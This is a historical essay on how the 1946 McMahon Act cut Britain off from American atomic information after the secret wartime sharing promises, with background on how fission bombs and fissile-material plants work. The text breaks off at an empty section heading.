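# The McMahon Act's cutoff of Britain and how allies reacted to American nuclear exclusivity

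## What an atomic bomb required, and who knew how to build one in 1945

The McMahon Act, formally the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, ended the sharing of atomic information between the United States and its wartime partners. Britain and Canada had taken part in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, and American leaders had secretly promised Britain that cooperation would continue after the war. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in 1952 and regained access to American weapon information in 1958. France built a bomb without any such arrangement, and Canada chose not to build one. Historians disagree about how far American exclusion caused these choices. The question has interested a new group of people since June 2026, when an American order barred foreigners from two leading AI models.

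How much exclusion could achieve depended on what a bomb needs, and on how much of it the allies already had.

### Two routes to fissile material

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Very few substances, called fissile materials, can sustain this chain reaction fast enough to explode. The two that mattered in the 1940s were highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

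Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb because about 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons without splitting. The other 0.7 percent is a lighter variant, or isotope, called uranium-235, which splits readily. Enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235 until it makes up most of the metal. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so a separation plant has to exploit the slight difference in their weight. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through a long series of very fine barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. In electromagnetic separation, magnets bend a stream of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms bend more sharply. Both methods worked, but they were very expensive. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts isotope separation at about 60 percent of the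 Manhattan Project's budget. For gaseous diffusion, 89 percent of the cost went into building the plant and the rest into running it.

Plutonium has to be manufactured. In a nuclear reactor, a controlled chain reaction in natural uranium turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, while graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) slows the neutrons. Workers then dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel and extract the plutonium, which can be separated chemically because it is a different element from uranium. Ord estimates that the American uranium process cost about three times as much as the plutonium process and yielded fewer bombs.

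### Weapon design and delivery

Fissile material explodes only above a critical mass, the amount at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those that escape through the surface. A bomb has to keep the material below that mass until the chosen moment, then exceed it very quickly, before the first heat blows the metal apart. With uranium-235, a kind of gun is enough, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of the metal into another.

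Plutonium from a reactor gives off too many stray neutrons for a gun-type bomb. The reaction would start while the pieces were approaching each other, and the bomb would fizzle. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, turned instead to implosion, in which a surrounding layer of high explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium inward. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so doubling the metal's density cuts the amount needed to a quarter. The squeeze has to be almost perfectly even, which the designers achieved with explosive lenses, blocks of faster and slower explosive that shape the shock wave. The plutonium route saved money on plants but made the weapon much harder to design.

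A finished weapon also needs a delivery system, the aircraft or missile that carries it to its target. In 1945 that meant a heavy bomber.

A state that wants to exclude an ally can therefore withhold knowledge, material or the means of delivery, which differ in how easily they can be withheld. A government can stop sharing knowledge with an ally but cannot take back what it has already taught, and scientists elsewhere may work out the rest. Ord recounts that after the news of fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Knowledge of how to run a large plant, however, comes mostly from running one.

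Material is easier to withhold, because a program needs a continuing supply of it. During the war Canada mined uranium and produced heavy water, but the United States controlled both through contracts. When Anglo-American cooperation broke down, the atomic laboratory in Montreal could not get what it needed to build a reactor. An ally that makes its own warheads may still depend on another country for the missiles to deliver them, and for spare parts and replacements. This dependence hardly mattered to Britain in 1945, because it had a large heavy bomber force.

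### Britain's early lead and its loss

Britain's lead in knowledge began in March 1940 with Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham. Most physicists who had considered a uranium bomb had assumed it would need tons of the metal. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, considered what would happen with nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons.

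An atomic bomb needed a very fast chain reaction. The number of neutrons grows as e^(t/τ), where τ is the time the number takes to multiply by e (about 2.7). With slowed neutrons, τ is at least a ten-thousandth of a second. In that time the heated uranium would expand and let the neutrons escape, so the explosion would be no bigger than an ordinary one. With fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, Frisch and Peierls put τ at about four billionths of a second. One neutron then becomes 10²⁴, enough to split a good part of a kilogram of uranium, in under a quarter of a microsecond.

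Frisch and Peierls assumed that a neutron travels 2.6 centimeters on average before it hits a nucleus, and calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimeters. A metal sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams. They suggested one kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb and estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

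*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds the 600-gram estimate far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound. Because mass rises with the cube of the radius, any error in the assumed 2.6 centimeters is compounded three times in the estimate. Frisch and Peierls' proposed method of separation, thermal diffusion in some 100,000 tubes, did not hold up either. Their conclusion that a bomb needed only kilograms of material did, and it brought a bomb within the reach of a government at war. In a second, plainer part of the memorandum, they added that no shelter would protect against such a weapon and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one. British ministers reasoned about deterrence in much the same way after the war.

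The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to test the idea, with research at four universities and Imperial Chemical Industries. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) judged a bomb practicable. It would contain about 25 pounds of uranium-235, explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT and fit into an existing bomber. A gaseous diffusion plant producing a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million, and the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee thought the effort worthwhile even if the war ended sooner, since no nation would want to be caught "without a weapon of such decisive possibilities."

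The Americans had been slower and, according to Ord, went two years without considering a fast-neutron bomb until the British told them about it. *Turning the Corner* relates that a draft of the MAUD report reached Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research, in July 1941, a few days after a disappointing review by the National Academy of Sciences. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, had meanwhile filed away his copy without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British side, discovered this when he flew over that August and took the case directly to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley.

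In October 1941 President Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries might work together on the bomb. Churchill took two months to send a cool, noncommittal reply. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, counts this among Churchill's more serious mistakes in dealing with Washington, because the offer may well have meant something close to equality. British scientists who visited early in 1942 found the Americans already ahead. When Churchill proposed pooling everything on equal terms that summer, Roosevelt was no longer interested.

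By then building a bomb depended more on material than on knowledge, and Britain could not compete. Its own project, code-named Tube Alloys, spent about half a million pounds in 1943. The Americans then expected their total bill to exceed a billion dollars, a figure that staggered the British, Fakley writes in *The British Mission*. The MAUD Committee had priced production of a kilogram of enriched uranium a day at £5 million, but British officials studying an independent program now estimated that construction alone would cost up to £50 million. The whole program would have required some 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably have come too late for the war in Europe. In the United States, by Lee's figures, the uranium site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed close to 75,000 people at its peak and the plutonium site at Hanford, Washington, almost 51,000. Britain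 gave up on building its own wartime bomb and, under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, sent its scientists across the Atlantic.

### Who worked on what

The British team at Los Alamos numbered only 19, some of them refugees from the continent, but it was close to the center of the design work. Six of its members led joint groups. Frisch's group was the first to demonstrate the critical mass of uranium-235 by experiment. James Tuck proposed explosive lenses for implosion, and Peierls worked on the mathematics of the shock waves. *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023) describes how William Penney, who later ran the British weapon program, calculated the height at which the bombs should explode over Japan. Another member, Klaus Fuchs, was passing what he learned to the Soviet Union. The team could join most parts of the laboratory, but Fakley notes that it could not join the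 groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

Fifteen British experts arrived in New York in December 1943 to review the design of the American gaseous diffusion plant. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, listened to their views before choosing a barrier that drew on British work and was made of powdered nickel from a factory in Wales. The experts also predicted that the plant could hardly reach full production before the end of 1946. It was producing enriched uranium in June 1945, which suggests that even well-informed Britons had little ability to judge what American industry could do. Most of the experts soon went home, and the last had left the diffusion work by the fall of 1944. About 35 other Britons joined Lawrence's electromagnetic project at Berkeley, where they had free access to the work, as they did at Oak Ridge, and most stayed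 until the end of the war.

Canadian and French scientists joined the work in Montreal. Members of Joliot-Curie's Paris team had escaped to Britain in 1940 with about 185 kilograms of heavy water, nearly the entire world supply at the time. American officials did not want them in the United States, partly for security and partly because the French held patents on chain reactions, so Britain and Canada set up a joint laboratory for them. It grew to more than 300 staff, about half of them Canadian, and designed reactors that used heavy water. The French members included Hans von Halban, Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who had spent part of 1942 in the American plutonium group in Chicago. From 1944 Groves let the laboratory see data from American research reactors, but he gave it no information about plutonium or the production reactors at Hanford. Its chemists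 did some work of their own on extracting plutonium from uranium.

### How much the British contribution weighed

The official American history of the Manhattan Project called British help "in no sense vital" and its technical side "practically nil." In August 1945 Groves thanked the British team for its "great contributions," but in his later memoir he called its work only "helpful." Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, considered the British there "absolutely essential" to the division's work.

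These judgments differ partly because they concern different parts of the project. Nineteen people could matter a great deal to a theory division but hardly at all to a construction program of a hundred thousand. Lee notes that British writers have tended to exaggerate their country's part and Americans to understate it. He concludes that the United States would have built the bomb without British help, though perhaps not by August 1945. That seems about right, and Britain's push in 1941 probably mattered more than anything the British did at Los Alamos. Even individual inventions there are hard to credit to one country. Moore and Brown (2021), in *Woolwich, Bruceton, Los Alamos*, trace the explosive lenses to prewar research and to exchanges well beyond the laboratory, and they decline to credit them to Tuck or anyone else.

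More important for what came later, the British government regarded the bomb as a joint discovery and expected a partner's share of the results. The knowledge the scientists took home also mattered. Fakley, himself a British defense official, sees no objective way to measure Britain's contribution to the project, but thinks it beyond dispute that Britain gained considerably from it.

### What each ally had in 1945

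| | Weapon design | Plants for fissile material | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Close knowledge of implosion, critical mass and blast; little on working plutonium metal | Good knowledge of both uranium separation methods; little on the plutonium production plants | No fissile material; the wartime ore from the Belgian Congo had gone to the United States |
| Canada | Very little | Heavy-water reactor design; some plutonium chemistry | A uranium mine and a heavy-water plant; no bomb material |
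| France | None | Reactor physics and plutonium chemistry, in the heads of a few scientists | No fissile material |

Britain understood the weapon better than the plants that produced its fissile material, and it understood the plants for plutonium, the cheaper route, least. Even its knowledge of the weapon's design was fragmentary, because Groves's security rules had confined people to their own tasks. Lee points out that combining this knowledge and machining components to unusual accuracy would take considerable work, and that producing fissile material would be particularly difficult. British scientists had helped to design reactors in Montreal, but none had worked at Hanford.

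## The secret wartime promises to share, 1942 to 1945

In June 1942, Churchill and Roosevelt discussed Tube Alloys at Hyde Park, the president's family home in New York. Churchill did not get a joint project that summer, but he thought he had a promise of information. According to Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, the two men agreed on unrestricted sharing but did not put it in writing. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks says that the State Department's historians found no official record of their substance. Kimball points out that the Americans running the project could therefore be ignorant of the promise, or pretend to be.

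### The restriction of January 1943

Late in 1942, as the Army Corps of Engineers was preparing to build the production plants, Conant urged Bush to settle how much to tell the British. *Conant on the role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, discusses Conant's memorandum. Conant thought allies should exchange military secrets only if doing so helped win the current war, and he did not think that telling the British everything would help. He also thought that nobody could share the science and keep the engineering secret without explicit rules, because research overlapped with development and the same people often did both.

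Bush used this argument, and some of Conant's sentences, in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), dated December 15. He considered ending all exchange, sharing everything, or sharing only what the recipient could use now, and recommended the last. The British would receive nothing about electromagnetic separation or the design of the bomb. They would receive scientific results on plutonium and heavy water, but no plant designs. Exchange would stay unrestricted only on gaseous diffusion, for which the British had their own process. American officials began to apply these rules in January 1943.

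Bush's main reason for a cutoff was that the British had no use for the designs. They had told him that neither Britain nor Canada could build production plants during the war. Secrecy would also be easier with fewer people informed, and the work was just beginning to yield very important military secrets. The Americans would lose little. British results on diffusion were helpful but not vital. Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water, but its plant would make only half a ton a month, and Bush expected American plants to make about two and a half tons a month by January 1944. He was less sure that the United States could do without Canadian uranium ore. He also decided that a cutoff would be fair, because nobody could say which side had borrowed more on diffusion and he considered plutonium an American invention.

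Money and trade mattered too. Bush put the cost of the whole program at about $400 million, and the United States would pay for all the plants. He also expected reactors to become a new source of power, possibly one large enough to change economic relations around the world. Bush did not use this as an argument for excluding Britain. But Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, told the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, that some American officials would return to big business after the war and were eager to keep control of the commercial uses. Kimball quotes the historian Robin Edmonds on the resulting suspicions. The Americans thought the British wanted to cash in cheaply on an enormous American enterprise, and the British thought the Americans wanted a military and industrial monopoly. Both suspicions were probably partly true.

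Whatever the motives behind it, the rule was hard for Britain to escape, because a country without plants had no immediate use for plant designs but would have more trouble building plants later without them.

### How Churchill got the decision reversed

Churchill had in mind a warning from his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, who had told him before the MAUD report appeared in 1941 that whoever owned a separation plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell did not want to be completely at a neighbor's mercy, however much he trusted him, as Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

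Churchill first raised the restriction with Hopkins, apparently at the Casablanca conference in January 1943, and Hopkins assured him that it would be put right once the president got home. In a telegram of February 16, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), Churchill complained that the War Department was asking for news of British experiments while refusing any information about its own. He sent Hopkins two more messages on February 27 and another on March 20, and in April his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, made inquiries through Halifax. The Office of the Historian's *List of papers* for that year's conferences shows that Hopkins first asked for more precise information, then promised to reply soon, and then promised to reply by the following Monday. Bush meanwhile defended the policy to Hopkins, arguing that information should go to people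 who needed it and could use it now for the war, and that giving it to people who wanted it for postwar purposes would only weaken security.

In May Churchill went to Washington with studies of an independent British bomb. These gave him little leverage, since his own officials doubted that Britain could finish one in time. On May 25 Cherwell told Hopkins and Bush that Britain wanted the bomb mainly to restrain the Soviet Union after the war. His candor probably did not help, because it confirmed that the British were thinking beyond the present war. Even so, Roosevelt reluctantly promised Churchill during the visit to restore the exchange.

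Roosevelt then did nothing about his commitment for eight weeks. Bush reported Cherwell's remarks to him on June 24 and came away believing that the president was "amazed" by them. Kimball is skeptical, since Roosevelt often left visitors thinking that he agreed with them. Churchill sent reminders on June 10 and July 9. Roosevelt asked Hopkins for advice, and on July 20 Hopkins recommended that he keep his commitment. That day Roosevelt ordered Bush to renew the full exchange. He seems to have acted more from a sense of personal obligation than from any need for British help.

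Churchill also lobbied Roosevelt's officials. According to the US Energy Department's OSTI, he told Bush that unless the two countries worked together, Germany or Russia might get the weapon first and use it for blackmail. He gave Stimson, the secretary of war, a draft agreement and sent Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, to Washington to negotiate. Conant still objected to a complete exchange. Bush opened the talks by sending Anderson extracts from the existing American policy, and they settled the rules on information in a few days. Bush recalled a year later in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that the political and postwar clauses came from Churchill's paper and that he had deliberately given no advice on them.

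### The Quebec Agreement, clause by clause

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement at Quebec on August 19, 1943. In the preamble, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they justified pooling the two countries' efforts as the quickest way to finish the project during the war, and noted that the United States was bearing far more of the expense.

Britain and the United States each promised never to use the atomic bomb against the other. Neither gave up anything by promising this, but the promise was slightly more valuable to Britain, which would not have its own bomb for years.

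Neither country could use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over a weapon that the United States would build and largely pay for, and gave the United States the same veto over Britain, which had no bomb. Churchill hardly used this power. In 1945 he initialed a minute, apparently without discussion, telling his officials to go along with whatever the Americans decided, and Britain consented in principle on July 4, before the first test, as Kimball relates in *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship* (2022). Congress learned of the veto only in 1947 and disliked it.

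Neither Britain nor the United States could give third parties information about Tube Alloys without the other's consent. Britain probably gave up more by agreeing to this, because French scientists worked in its Montreal laboratory and it could no longer decide alone what to tell France.

**Industry and trade.** The president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any postwar industrial or commercial benefits. Churchill disclaimed all interest in them beyond what the president considered "fair and just." This was the largest British concession, because it gave the president the final say over Britain's place in a possible new industry, and Britain got nothing specific in return. Churchill evidently accepted this to remove the American suspicion that he was after commercial advantage. The clause covered only industry and commerce, so it did not rule out a British bomb.

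The Combined Policy Committee in Washington was to agree on the program of work, review it, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. Its American members were Stimson, Bush and Conant. Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin sat for Britain, and C. D. Howe for Canada, which had not signed the agreement. Kimball calls the Canadian role pro forma and attributes it to Canada's uranium. Britain gained a formal voice in the project, but the United States gave up little, because it held half the seats and each government kept control over its own members. The committee became more important in June 1944, when the allies added a subsidiary, the Combined Development Trust, to buy uranium ore jointly.

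The same clause set the rules for sharing information. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information. Researchers were to have "full and effective interchange," but only with people working on the same part of the subject. For large plants, the committee would approve special arrangements where they helped finish the project sooner.

Churchill had regained a good deal of access for Britain. British scientists could now join the work at Los Alamos and on electromagnetic separation, which Bush's rules had closed to them entirely. But the agreement's wording preserved much of Bush's policy. Hanford stayed closed to the British because they had no group working on the same part of the subject, plutonium production reactors, and because showing them the plants would not have made the bomb ready any sooner.

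The agreement also left Britain's postwar position unclear. The promises about use and disclosure had no time limit, but the exchange of information served a wartime project, and the text did not require it to continue after the war. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, later wrote in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the agreement's sole object had been to complete the weapon as early as possible during the war.

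Churchill knew that he had taken a risk. In May 1944 he told Cherwell that later generations might judge the agreement "too confiding on our part," but he was sure that Britain could not have got better terms. He added that he did not fear the Americans would cheat.

### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Four months later Churchill obtained the postwar promise that the Quebec Agreement lacked. After a second conference at Quebec, he stayed with Roosevelt at Hyde Park on September 18 and 19, 1944. According to the Office of the Historian, the two men talked informally and Roosevelt, as was his custom, kept no minutes. They initialed a three-paragraph aide-mémoire, a written summary of what they had agreed. Atomic Archive reproduces the full text in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944).

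In the first paragraph of the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected telling the world about the project as a step toward international control. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged both men to be more open, to avoid a nuclear arms race after the war. They also agreed that when a bomb was ready, it "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese." Their decision preserved the two countries' joint monopoly for the time being but ruled out an early approach to the Soviet Union. In the last paragraph, they ordered inquiries into Bohr to make sure he was not leaking information to the Russians.

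The promise to Britain, which came between the two, was that "full collaboration" in developing Tube Alloys "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. This was much better for Britain than anything in the Quebec Agreement, because it explicitly covered military work after the war and, on its face, the United States could not withdraw alone. It also fitted poorly with the president's power to set Britain's commercial terms, since full collaboration suggests a partnership. The United States took on an obligation with no end date and gained little it did not already have.

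But Roosevelt and Churchill's promise was a single sentence that did not define "full collaboration" or mention plant designs, which had been central to the 1943 quarrel. A later American government could claim to be keeping the promise while sharing very little.

Churchill and Roosevelt discussed the bomb for the last time on February 15, 1945, aboard an American cruiser at Alexandria. Churchill read out a proposal for Britain to develop its own bomb after the war, and by his account Roosevelt "made no objection of any kind." Roosevelt's failure to object was weak evidence of consent, and the understanding was again between the two leaders alone.

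### Why the promises were weak

Both documents were secret executive agreements, which a president makes on his own authority. A treaty would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress can pass a law that conflicts with either, but senators who have voted for a treaty at least know it exists. Roosevelt never showed these two agreements to Congress. In 1952 Senator McMahon told Churchill that Congress would not have passed his Act if its members had known about the sharing agreement. Kimball takes the remark from the diaries of Churchill's doctor, Lord Moran. McMahon may only have been polite to a visiting prime minister, and the reaction in 1947 suggests that Congress might not have been so generous. Still, because the agreements were secret, nobody could put the British case to the people writing the law.

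The promises also depended on Roosevelt and Churchill, but Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Churchill lost office that July. The officials who remained had never been enthusiastic. On September 22, 1944, three days after the Hyde Park meeting, Roosevelt told Bush that he wanted complete exchange with Britain after the war. Bush disagreed but felt unable to argue with Cherwell in the room, as he recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference*. On September 25 he complained to Stimson, as he told Conant in a memorandum that day, that the president had negotiated with Churchill without consulting his American advisers and had thought the matter "only part way through." Conant believed that Roosevelt had only a "fleeting interest in the atom."

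Roosevelt may not have told any of them that he had initialed a document. Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, was at Hyde Park and mentioned the discussion in his memoirs, and a note on the British copy records that Leahy received a copy to pass to Cherwell. Brown's claim that Roosevelt never disclosed the aide-mémoire to any member of his government is therefore slightly too strong. After Roosevelt's death, the responsible officials could not find an authenticated text because someone had misfiled the American copy, which is now among Roosevelt's papers at Hyde Park.

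Stimson had to ask the British for their copy. Churchill sent him a photostat around the time of the Potsdam conference in July 1945. In his covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, he explained that a special section of the Air Ministry had taken the photograph and a trusted officer had flown it out. The missing copy explains less of what followed than it might seem to. It made the promise look doubtful at a bad moment, but American officials had the text several months before they began negotiating with Britain over postwar cooperation.

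## How the McMahon Act ended the sharing, November 1945 to August 1946

The United States stopped sharing atomic information with Britain nearly a year before Congress prohibited it. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, later complained that American officials had cut off the supply when the war ended, saying that nothing more would come until the governments had made new arrangements. Harry Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died, summarizes the complaint in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an installment of his memoirs, and quotes from the messages he and Attlee exchanged. Attlee went to Washington in November 1945 to get the sharing started again.

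### The memorandum of November 16

On November 15, Attlee, Truman and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, signed a public declaration calling for a United Nations commission to prevent the military use of atomic energy. The next day they signed a short, unpublished memorandum on cooperation among themselves. Sir John Anderson had worked out the memorandum with Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor as secretary of war.

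In the memorandum, the three leaders stated their desire for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy." They agreed that the Combined Policy Committee and the Combined Development Trust, which bought uranium, should continue in a suitable form, and they asked the committee to recommend arrangements. Their statement was vaguer than Roosevelt's promise in the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, since they did not say what cooperation covered or mention plants.

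The British may not have pressed for help with a plant. TIME reported that shortly before Attlee left for Washington, Churchill and Ernest Bevin, Attlee's foreign secretary, urged the House of Commons to accept a temporary American monopoly of atomic manufacture. That makes it easier to believe Truman's later claim that nobody had told him he was promising such help.

Anderson and General Groves also drew up headings for a full agreement. When the Combined Policy Committee met on December 4, Patterson explained that there had been too little time during Attlee's visit to write a formal document. The new agreement would replace the whole Quebec Agreement, including the clause that let the president set Britain's commercial terms. The committee asked Groves, the British diplomat Roger Makins and a Canadian to draft it as an executive agreement, the same form that had left the wartime promises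 weak.

### Article 102 and the deadlock of April 1946

The draft was favorable to Britain. The three governments would exchange the information each needed for its own program, and in accompanying letters the president would lift all restrictions on British commercial use. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a list of the American documents from 1946, shows the draft was ready for a committee meeting on February 15.

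While the committee was considering the proposed agreement, the American members raised Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires member states to register new international agreements with the UN for publication. Publication would have revealed that the three governments calling for international control were arranging to help one another produce fissile material. Britain had meanwhile announced plans for large plutonium reactors, and the Americans now doubted whether they should help build them at all.

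In April the British suggested that, instead of a formal agreement, the committee record its conclusions in its minutes and cooperation proceed on that basis until the UN talks were over. The American members, supported by the Canadian, replied that this would still change the basis of cooperation set at Quebec and that they would still have to report it. The British answered that in that case the November memorandum had no effect, since they were not getting the information they needed. On April 15 the committee gave up and referred the matter to the three governments.

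Article 102 was a real legal difficulty, but probably not the main one. Arneson notes that the modus vivendi of January 1948, the informal arrangement that finally replaced the Quebec Agreement, was an agreed minute of this same committee. So the Americans accepted in 1948 much the same device they had rejected in 1946. In 1946 they still wanted the UN negotiations to succeed and did not want to help Britain build a plutonium plant. By 1948 they had lost hope in the negotiations and badly wanted more uranium.

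### Attlee's claim and Truman's refusal

Attlee cabled Truman on April 16, arguing that "full and effective" cooperation required at least a full interchange of information and a fair division of material. The Americans held most of the engineering knowledge only because the two countries had agreed during the war to build the plants in the United States.

Truman replied on April 20 that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to help Britain design, build or run plants after the war, so any such duty had to come from the November memorandum. He found the memorandum's language "very general" and thought it covered only basic scientific information. He said he would not have signed it if anyone had told him it was meant to create such a duty. He also did not want people to say that, on the morning after the three leaders called for international control, he had agreed to help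 Britain build an atomic plant.

Attlee also asked Mackenzie King to take a strong position on what the memorandum meant. King declined, and on April 29 a Canadian diplomat instead sent a letter saying that Canada's actions showed how King understood cooperation. Canada had given the Americans full information about its work, and an American official was permanently stationed at Chalk River, the Canadian reactor site. Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, called the letter a way to avoid interpreting the memorandum (Acheson, 1946, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*). He was probably right. Canada was on Britain's side in practice, but Attlee had to argue the case alone.

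Attlee's long answer arrived on June 7. He recalled that British scientists had been among the first to explore the possibility of a bomb, and that Britain had concentrated on radar and jet propulsion while helping the American project in the belief that it would have free access to the results. British representatives had made clear during the drafting that their own program would include large plants. Attlee pointed out that cooperation was continuing on uranium, where the Americans benefited, and asked why the pooling of information should stop.

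Truman read the Quebec Agreement more accurately than Attlee did, since it provided for exchanging plant designs only where this would speed up the wartime project. Attlee's account of the history was also rather flattering to Britain, which had responded coolly to Roosevelt's offer in 1941. But Truman's reading of the November memorandum was strained. "Full" is an odd word for an exchange limited to basic science, especially when the leaders had also kept a committee that dealt with production and raw materials. Neither man mentioned the Hyde Park aide-mémoire in the passages that Truman published, although it was the best evidence for the British claim.

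Truman did not reply immediately. He explained in his memoirs that he could not state a policy until Congress acted, and that any bill it passed was clearly going to restrict cooperation with Britain.

### How the bill changed in Congress

Congress had been arguing mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy in the United States. The Army supported the first bill, which it had helped draft and which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. Bush, Conant and Groves all testified for the administration at the House hearings. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected to the bill's secrecy and thought it gave the military too much power. TIME reported that they thought the bill reflected the Army's view of the atom as mainly a weapon. They campaigned for longer hearings, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy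 Act of 1946* describes broad public support for the scientists. Truman eventually abandoned the bill.

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired a special Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill on December 20. He proposed a civilian commission and tried to separate "basic scientific information," which anyone could share, from "related technical information," which the government would restrict. Britain already understood much of the science and mainly wanted technical information. Even McMahon's liberal first draft might therefore have kept plant designs from the British, though it offered some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries.

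On February 1, in *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, Truman (1946) asked that the bill provide for a government monopoly of fissile material, genuine freedom of research and a commission able to carry out future international agreements at once, including agreements on sharing information. He did not mention the agreements the United States already had.

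The Canadian spy case became public later that month. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with documents exposing a network of Soviet agents. The three leaders had already known about it when they met in November. One of the agents was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal laboratory and later went to prison. Brown argues that the news came at a critical point for the bill and strengthened opponents of any exchange with other countries. It also damaged the scientists' cause, because Nunn May said he had acted from social responsibility, and many of them were saying similar things in public about sharing knowledge. The bill's section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information."

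The change had other causes besides the spy case. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that the drafters had trouble separating basic from technical information, a difficulty Conant had warned of in 1942. Members of Congress also doubted that the 1917 espionage law was strong enough to protect atomic secrets. Most senators had wanted secrecy from the start. TIME's *All Over Again* reports that McMahon's committee argued for five months about whether civilians or soldiers should guard the secret but agreed that someone should. Without the spy case, Congress would probably still have passed a restrictive law, perhaps with more room for exchanging scientific results.

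McMahon submitted his committee's report, *Atomic energy act of 1946* (1946), on April 19, the day before Truman refused Attlee's request. The Senate passed the bill on June 1. The House passed its version on July 20 by 265 votes to 79, and the two chambers agreed on a compromise on July 26, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman signed it on August 1. The scientists had won civilian control, but late changes had added the heavy penalties for spreading secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

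### What the Act prohibited

The final text, the US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), defines restricted data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using fissile material to generate power. The new Atomic Energy Commission could release particular data if publication would not harm national security. Otherwise, anything within the definition was secret from the moment it existed, and no official had to classify it. Quist calls such information "born classified." Congress made no exception for knowledge that British or Canadian scientists had contributed.

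The act's rule on foreign exchange was narrower than its reputation suggests, because it covered only the industrial use of atomic energy, not weapons. It allowed "no exchange of information with other nations" on industrial use until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed against the destructive use of atomic energy. But the act classed weapon information as restricted data, so the commission had to control it in the interest of "the common defense and security," and anyone who disclosed it risked prosecution.

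The maximum penalties depended on motive:

| Disclosing restricted data | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| With intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it |
| With intent to give any foreign nation an advantage | 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine |
| With reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation | 10 years in prison and a $10,000 fine |

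Brown writes that passing on restricted data was punishable by death, but the death penalty applied only to people who meant to harm the United States. An engineer who gave plant designs to a British friend to help Britain risked 20 years in prison. For this offense, Congress treated Britain like any other foreign nation, whether ally or enemy.

Congress also barred the commission from distributing fissile material to any foreign government and barred everyone from exporting it. Americans could not "directly or indirectly" take part in producing it abroad, so the British could not hire the American firms that had built Oak Ridge and Hanford for a plant of their own. The commission could still license exports of uranium ore if it did not consider them harmful to national security.

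Under one provision of the Act, a treaty approved by the Senate or an international agreement approved by Congress would override any conflicting part of the Act, but only if the United States made it after the Act became law. The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire predated the Act, and Congress had approved neither. A president who wanted to restore the exchange of plant designs or weapon information would therefore need Congress's support.

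### What stopped and what continued

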